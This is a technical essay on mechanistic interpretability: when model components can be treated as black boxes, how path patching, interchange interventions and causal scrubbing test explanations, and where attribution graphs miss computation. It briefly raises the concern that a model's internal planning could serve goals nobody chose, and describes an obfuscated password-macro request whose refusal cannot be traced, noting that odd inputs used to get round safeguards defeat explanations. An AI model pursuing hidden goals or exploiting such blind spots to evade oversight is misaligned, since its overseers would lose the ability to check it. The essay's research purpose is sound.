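In their 2000 paper "Thinking about Mechanisms", the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver call an explanation a mechanism sketch if some of its stages are black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill in. They contrast it with a mechanism schema, an abstract description whose missing details someone could supply. A program that calls a sorting routine resembles a schema, because anyone can read the routine's code. The account of how Pythia recalls an athlete's sport is a sketch.

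Even a complete explanation leaves some components unexplained. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neuron in the brain, whose firing a scientist can treat as a basic activity or explain by the opening and closing of ion channels. In their view, neither level is the correct one, and the choice depends on the researcher's purpose. They argue that the same holds for artificial networks, where one way of dividing up a model may suit controlling its outputs and another detecting deception.

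Researchers can therefore reasonably treat a component as a black box for one question and open it for another. A table is enough to predict which sport Pythia will name for a known athlete, but it doesn't help explain why the model associates an invented name with basketball. It also isn't enough for someone who wants to change a stored fact by editing the weights, because they would have to know the steps of the lookup. Earlier studies found that the best place to edit a fact is often not where localisation methods find it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds where it interferes with a step the lookup needs, which may be some distance from where the model stores the fact.

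A sketch can also hide what is missing from an explanation. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver warned against filler terms, words such as "process", "encode" and "represent" that sound like an explanation but cover a gap. "Lookup" could easily become a filler term. It is useful for the athlete circuit because researchers can give the output for each name on their list. Saying that a block of layers "handles entities" would be filler if no one could predict the block's output for any particular entity.

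### Reasoning inside the closed part

The most pressing question about an advanced model may be what it is reasoning about and for what purpose. Black-boxing would fail badly if that reasoning happened in a component that researchers had chosen not to examine. One commenter on *Fact Finding* hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on uninterpretable memorisation. If so, researchers might be able to recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they couldn't explain how the model recalls those facts or list them all.

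The commenter connected this hope with an older distinction from discussions of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Top-level reasoning uses methods that the system's designers understand, while subsystem reasoning arises within the system and uses an algorithm they don't understand. In AlphaGo, the Go program, the top level includes the tree search and the training procedure. The subsystem is whatever the policy network does to propose moves, which might include predicting their consequences. The concern linked to MIRI was that in more capable systems, subsystems would do the planning, and that this planning would serve goals nobody had chosen. One response was to hope that most of the reasoning would continue to happen at the top level.

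Black-boxing relies on a similar hope, with the explained circuits as the top level and the black-boxed components as the subsystems. AlphaGo isn't a reassuring precedent, because much of its skill is inside the policy network, even though that network's interface is simple (it takes a board position and outputs move probabilities). DeepMind reported in 2016 that the policy network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. In a language model, the boundary between the two levels is also less clear, because nobody designed it.

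The hope needs a definition of "interesting" that doesn't simply mean "not memorised", or it is true by definition. One way to make it testable is to ask whether a model's recall and its reasoning use different parts. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried this on Qwen2.5-7B by disabling the layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of task:

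| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised for recall | −15% | −2% |
| Specialised for reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Control set of the same size | −2% | −2% |

The pattern matches the hope, but the evidence is limited. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15% is four or five answers. Some of the reasoning questions also supplied the necessary facts. For example, one stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues also describe early layers as serving recall and late ones as serving reasoning, but their own list of consistently specialised layers assigns layers 1 and 2 to reasoning and layer 25 to recall.

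*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations can separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recall. This finding is even weaker evidence, because a model could distinguish the two types of prompt and still process both with the same components.

A more informative experiment removed memorised material from the weights and measured which abilities suffered. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the idea that many texts share the weights behind a general skill, while only a few texts use the weights behind a memorised passage. They wrote each MLP weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

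W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢ · vⱼᵀ

Here the vⱼ are the main directions along which the matrix's inputs vary, the uᵢ are the main directions of the loss gradients at its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of each piece. They ranked the pieces by λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ measures the strength of the gradients along uᵢ and μⱼ the strength of the inputs along vⱼ. This product estimates the curvature of the loss, averaged over many texts, as the weights change in the direction of that piece. Pieces that many texts depend on score high, while those that matter to only a few score low because their effects nearly vanish in the average.

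They then deleted the low-scoring pieces from three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, keeping 60% of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Its general ability to predict text became somewhat worse, with perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

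| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The first three rows support the hope. The model could still reason about facts supplied in the prompt, but its own store of facts had clearly shrunk. The loss was greatest for rarer facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

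By contrast, the edit impaired arithmetic. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. In this model, arithmetic depended on weights more like those behind recitation than those behind logic, although most people would count it as reasoning. Merullo and colleagues could not say why. The model may have memorised sums, or it may compute them by a precise method that few other tasks use. Either would produce low average curvature, so the ranking doesn't separate stored answers from specialised procedures.

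Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, make it somewhat more plausible that models have specialised machinery. They traced the most important connections for various tasks in five models and measured how much these connections overlapped. Calculating with digits and calculating with number words used similar connections. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it used different ones, so the operation mattered more than the symbols. Arithmetic also shared few connections with grammatical tasks. But they treated each MLP layer as a single unit, so two tasks could use the same layer through different connections. Their result therefore doesn't show that arithmetic has its own block that researchers could treat as a black box.

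Behavioural evidence also indicates that stored knowledge affects reasoning even when the prompt contains everything a model needs. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked models to reason about the result. Every model did worse on questions whose answers changed with the replacement, while the effect on questions whose answers stayed the same ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. These results suggest that familiar names help models in ways beyond supplying facts, but behaviour alone can't show which components are responsible.

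Recall and reasoning therefore seem to be only partly separate. If researchers treated everything that resembled memory in OLMo as a black box, they would probably hide some of the calculation too. This would be acceptable for arithmetic, because anyone can check a sum without knowing how the model reached it. It would be less acceptable for a component that judges what a user wants, because researchers have no table of right answers to compare it with.

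## Testing whether a component can be treated as a black box

A specification can be false, because the component outputs something other than what researchers wrote down, or true but irrelevant, because the model gets its answer by a route that avoids the component. The three main tests for these failures are path patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, which all replace activations and measure the effect on the output. Geiger (2025) unifies these and many other interpretability methods in the theory of causal abstraction, under which an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

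### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream, so a changed answer doesn't show which later component used that output. Path patching changes it only for chosen recipients. Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head uses the country that a block of MLP layers adds at "Colosseum". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the block's output. In a second run, on the Colosseum prompt, only the head receives the saved output in place of the original, and the rest of the run proceeds from the head's altered output. If the answer moves towards "France", the head uses what the block adds. Repeating this for each later component shows which ones use the block's output, and the specification has to cover whatever they use.

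The reverse procedure checks whether information about the landmark bypasses the block. The researcher leaves the routes through the block unchanged and feeds the Louvre prompt into every route around it. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the question stays the same. If the answer is still "Italy", the other routes contribute little information about the landmark, at least on this prompt.

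Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write out the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with a residual stream, this gives

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With the same prompt in all four places, G is the original network. The hypothesis that f₁ ignores the output of f₀ then amounts to a prediction that replacing x₃ alone changes nothing. They score a hypothesis as

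proportion explained = 1 − (average change from replacing the unimportant paths) / (average change from replacing all paths)

They tried this on a well-known account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage. In this account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, and a second-layer head then attends to a position marked with the current token. The account was roughly right about the mechanism, but in a two-layer model its paths explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process a token without moving it raised the figure to 48.6%.

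Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also show how such scores can make a hypothesis look better than it is. If a model is usually right and very confident, replacing its whole input raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%. If researchers average the losses before comparing them, prompts on which the altered model does better cancel those on which it does worse. When rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect instead of the average.

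### Interchange interventions

Path patching needs no specification, and so it cannot show that one is correct. An interchange intervention can. The researcher takes a base prompt and a source prompt, moves the component's output from the source run into the base run, and compares the model's answer with the one the specification predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

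IIA = (1/N) · Σₙ 1[ f(xₙ; B ← B(x′ₙ)) = A(xₙ; s ← s(x′ₙ)) ]

Here xₙ is the base prompt and x′ₙ the source prompt of the nth pair. The left side is the model's answer when component B's output is taken from the source run. The right side is the answer of algorithm A, the explanation run as a program, when the specified value s is taken from the source prompt. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

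The following example is invented. A model completes prompts such as "The body of a sparrow is covered in". Researchers believe that a block of early layers outputs one of three categories (mammal, bird or fish) and that later layers turn the category into "fur", "feathers" or "scales". They keep only animals for which the model's ordinary answer fits this account, then make 100 swaps:

| Type of swap | Predicted answer | Swaps | As predicted |
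|---|---|---|---|
| Between categories | The source animal's covering | 60 | 51 |
| Within a category | No change | 40 | 37 |
| Total | | 100 | 88 |

The IIA is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%. The baseline for comparison is 40%, the score of a component with no influence on the answer. Such a component would leave all 100 answers unchanged and so pass every swap within a category.

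The individual failures are more informative than the total. Suppose the model kept its original answer in six of the nine failures between categories. Some other route probably carries the category for those animals. Suppose it answered "leather" in the other three, which fits neither animal. The imported vector may then have clashed with something else in the run. The three failures within a category are more direct evidence against the specification. If replacing a trout's vector with a salmon's changes the answer, the component's output contains something besides the category, and the later layers use it.

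A low score can also result from testing the wrong part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists this as a limitation of the method, because the analyst has to guess which alignments between algorithm and network to try and can miss real structure by guessing wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually replace one value at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which combines in one run every replacement that should leave performance intact.

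Its worked example is a small network that takes several numbers as input. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, node B does the same for the second number, node D computes whether either is true, and node C doesn't matter. A's value on an input beginning 5, 6 should therefore be interchangeable with its value on an input beginning 8, 0, since both 5 and 8 exceed 3. C's value should be interchangeable with its value on any input.

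The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each node that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which that node should have the same value, then does the same for that node's inputs. For each node that supposedly doesn't matter, it uses the activation from a random input. It repeats this over many samples and compares the average performance with the original. In the animal example, the model would run on a sparrow prompt, with the block's output taken from a prompt about another bird and the supposedly irrelevant activations taken from unrelated prompts. If the model still answers "feathers" about as often as before, the hypothesis passes the test.

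Redwood Research acknowledges that this tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. It checks which inputs a component treats alike, but not what the resulting groups mean. A specification that swapped the labels "mammal" and "fish" would group the animals identically and get the same score. An interchange intervention would expose the mistake, because it checks for a particular answer. Scrubbing also takes a lot of compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes the approach as often intractable in practice.

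### A task explained by whole attention heads

The best-known application of these ideas, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), predates most of the theory. It studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

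They introduced path patching to find the parts of the model responsible, working backwards from the output. For the replacement activations they used sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no repeated name. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class of head | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has occurred before |
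| Previous token, induction | Detect the same repetition by a second method |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Each role is a short specification, and Wang and colleagues tested several of them separately. To check that name movers copy names in general, they multiplied the vectors for various names by each head's OV matrix. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what information the repetition-detecting heads pass on. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with the first "John" in a different place had at least 88% of the effect of patching the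 S-inhibition heads themselves, compared with less than 8% for outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place. The repetition-detecting heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it is.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit's heads with averages, except the MLP layers, and measured how much higher the model still scored the right name. The full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 on average. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full model's performance. They also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it more likely to score the wrong name higher. This happened 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while repeating "John" once more gave an error rate of only 0.4%. They acknowledge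 that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

"Interpretability in the Wild" treats much of the model as a black box. It doesn't explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, and its circuit analysis left the MLP layers running as usual. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the unexplained layers matter collectively.

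### Backup components

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they removed all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This is an example of self-repair. The researchers speculated that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

Redundancy can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. The two are equally small, so preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help. Setting individual nodes by hand reveals what each explanation leaves out.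 If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the real output becomes 1, but the explanation with only A still predicts 0.

Wang and colleagues proposed a similar check, which they called completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the preferences F that remained:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing the same set of components from the circuit and the full model produced only a small difference between them when the set was chosen at random or by class. A search for the worst set found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. So the circuit could break almost completely under a removal that the full model tolerated, or the reverse. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads had come within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness, closer than the larger circuit that included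 them, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the less complete explanation.

Swapping a black-boxed component's output avoids deleting it, but normally inactive components may respond to a swap as well.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of average activations lowered it. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit could score well on average and still fail to match the model on many sentences.

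Redwood Research argues that ablations should replace a component's activations with those from other inputs, since zeros and averages put the network into states it would not normally reach. But a tiny transformer with a known program suggests that there may be no single correct choice. The program computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting them to zero erases the position and breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

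The athlete study's ablations averaged over athletes, which kept anything common to all of them, so the ablations could hardly reveal the role of MLP layer 1. The specification of any black box should therefore state which variation the test removed.

The choice of examples matters too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing a set of examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a model may use different mechanisms for examples that researchers consider one task, in which case a single circuit for all of them can mislead. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits.

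### Dormant pathways

Researchers often want to swap only the part of an activation that carries one feature, such as a single direction in the vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can have the intended effect by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, which is x again. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would affect the output. Suppose the network runs on an input of 1, but the component of its hidden values along the direction that combines the first two equally is replaced with the one from an input of 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This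 is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. An MLP layer sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find the direction there that best controls which name the model outputs, and did the same for the residual stream. They then removed from each direction the part that later weights ignore:

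| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that should be irrelevant eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP layer but barely changes the effect of the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual stream direction as a real representation of the name's position.

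Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the diagnostic to the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the ignored part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the diagnostic also flags a correct result as an illusion. They attribute the 4.2% to a failed search, since their own studies have reached an IIA of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting flipped answers is too strict a measure, because several components often share a signal and a single one can shift the odds a lot without changing the answer.

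Wu and colleagues are right that the diagnostic can give misleading results, but the whole-layer result seems hard to reconcile with the idea that this layer normally carries the position. A researcher who treated the layer as a single black box would have swapped its entire output, found no useful effect, and drawn the right conclusion. The risk comes from searching inside a component for the part that gives the expected result. Comparing that part with the whole component is a precaution that takes little extra work.

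### Several explanations that all pass

Even if an explanation passes every test, an incompatible one may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

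As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues left open whether the problem persists in language models. Work from 2026 suggests that it does:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.
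- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternatives are common when the model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the model that some are bound to produce nearly the same output.

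Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, in which case several can be equally good. Black-boxing fits this view well, because a researcher who needs only a component's outputs doesn't have to choose between accounts of its inside that imply the same outputs. But the choice of which components to explain, and where to draw the boundary around the rest, isn't unique either.

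Researchers also cannot assume that rival circuits are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Finding that an MLP block matters for a task is weak evidence that the block does anything particular to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and layers overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one input to the next.

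### Translations that can fit anything

Even a successful swap proves little if the map between vectors and symbols is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The first assumption lets the map recover the exact input from an activation. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer and, by the second assumption, substitute an activation that makes the network give that answer. The resulting IIA is 100%, but the map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

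Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained flexible maps between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the IOI task, and reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps scored much lower on untrained models and improved roughly as the models learned. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names.

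Swapping a component's entire output requires no such map, so the theorem doesn't affect that test. The risk arises when researchers translate a component's output into a table entry, or a table entry back into activations. The athlete study was partly protected because Google DeepMind's team took its readout from the weights of an attention head instead of fitting one to the answers. When researchers have to fit a map, they can keep it simple and test it on names that weren't used to fit it.

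*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the grammatical number of a verb appeared to depend on the gender of its subject. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends matching each variable to a separate set of activations, testing whether parts left out of the explanation have no influence, and changing several variables at once, since swapping one at a time can miss interactions. It adds that these precautions reduce the risk of a contrived map but don't eliminate it.

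## When the black box contains the answer: attention in circuit tracing

Unlike the athlete study, circuit tracing fixes in advance, for every prompt, what it leaves unexplained. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses it to graph the steps by which a language model arrives at its next token. The method breaks the MLP layers, which earlier circuit studies mostly left alone, into readable features. It takes as given where each attention head attends and whatever the features fail to reproduce in the MLP layers.

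### How circuit tracing works

The method relies on transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of MLP layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W(k→ℓ) · a(k)

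where the sum runs over layers k up to and including ℓ, a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ. Training brings ŷ as close as possible to the real output y while penalising the use of many features at once. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million and 30 million features respectively.

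The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so to study a particular prompt they correct it in two ways. They add the error in each MLP output, y − ŷ, back in as a constant. They also record the attention patterns and the scaling factors for normalising activations from the original model's run, and hold both fixed. The corrected model reproduces every output of the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the added constants would guarantee it however bad the transcoder was.

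The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the constants. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The linear weight adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads, without passing through another feature. All the edges into a feature sum to its total input before its nonlinear function.

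This formula holds only if w is constant, so the method freezes attention. Suppose a "located in Italy" feature at "Colosseum" has activation 5, a head at "of" puts an attention weight of 0.8 on that token, and the head's OV part passes the feature on to a "say Italy" feature with strength 0.5. The edge is 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2, and doubling the activation doubles it to 4. In the real model, the head may attend to "Colosseum" partly because of the "located in Italy" feature. Doubling the activation might then raise the attention weight to 0.9 and the contribution to 4.5, so no constant weight would describe the connection. With attention frozen, direct effects are exact, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, they leave out any influence features have on attention patterns.

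A frozen attention pattern is a black box specified only by a recording of its output on one prompt. Error nodes are worse because the graph gives them no inputs. Researchers know what vector an error node adds on the prompt, but they can't trace where it came from.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

Without the corrections, the 18-layer model's replacement model with the largest set of features chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they included only cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active.

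Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both compactly. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features alone. For a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

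| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, a three-step path retains only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because its paths are shorter.

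Shorter paths can hide part of the mechanism too. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents how it reaches "Denmark".

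Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and compared the effects in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew significantly over later layers. In a separate experiment on 20 prompts, they ablated features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it.

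Neither the scores nor these experiments can detect what frozen attention leaves out. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed in the original model as well, so a feature that works by changing where a head attends would appear to do nothing. The scores penalise only error nodes, so a graph could score a perfect 1 on both and still not explain why any head attended where it did.

### Three prompts on which the graph misses the point

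For many prompts, leaving attention out does little harm. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, one path from "plays" and "sport" promotes sports in general, while another from "Jordan" promotes basketball, much as Chughtai and colleagues had found with other methods. The prompt names only one athlete, so it is unlikely to puzzle readers that heads attend to the name. Ameisen and colleagues still describe the lookup at "Jordan" as a complex set of mechanisms, and they group a variety of features there into a single unit.

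Addition also worked well. Given "36+59=", Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. The researchers warn against reading too much into such neat results, because suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

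The method fails on a much simpler task. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The standard explanation is induction, in which one head marks "Sally" as following "Aunt" and a later head finds that mark and copies the name. Both steps depend on where heads attend, but the graph contains only an edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". It therefore shows only that the model repeated a word from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a step backwards, since older methods could explain induction.

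The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the only interesting part of the task. If 1945 had been option C, the graph would presumably have looked much the same, except for the letter.

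In the third case, the missing step is hidden in error nodes. A user asks Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, misspelling the key words and jumbling their capitals, and Haiku refuses. Features related to refusal are active where the reply begins. Tracing them back leads to the scrambled words, but almost every node there is an error node, so the trace can't go further. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and does badly on text this strange. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use odd inputs, so explanations are most likely to fail on some of the prompts that safety researchers care about most.

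Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. The researchers found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have omitted them.

Freezing attention was therefore harmless only on prompts where attention was not central to the computation, and the graph doesn't show which prompts those are. The DeepMind team had at least checked that their block of MLP layers mattered for identifying the sport and that the earlier text did not. Circuit tracing treats attention as a black box on every prompt, so researchers have to judge each time whether attention contains the part of the computation they want to explain.

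### Scoring pairs of features

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to explain attention by training a layer of many simple heads to imitate a real attention layer, but they could not get the training to work well. Multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns, worked better. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that computations are spread across several heads, so attention also has a form of superposition. But because these transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, they cannot explain why a head attends to particular positions.

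Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a more direct approach in July 2025. The score that a head's QK part gives to a pair of positions is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking (the query) and x_k is the residual stream at a position it could look at (the key). They used sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features plus a constant term and an error. Multiplying out the formula then gives one term for each pair of features,

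aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ · W_QK · vⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, and uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. A large positive term means that this pair of features makes the head look from q to k. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 such terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. They call the method QK attribution.

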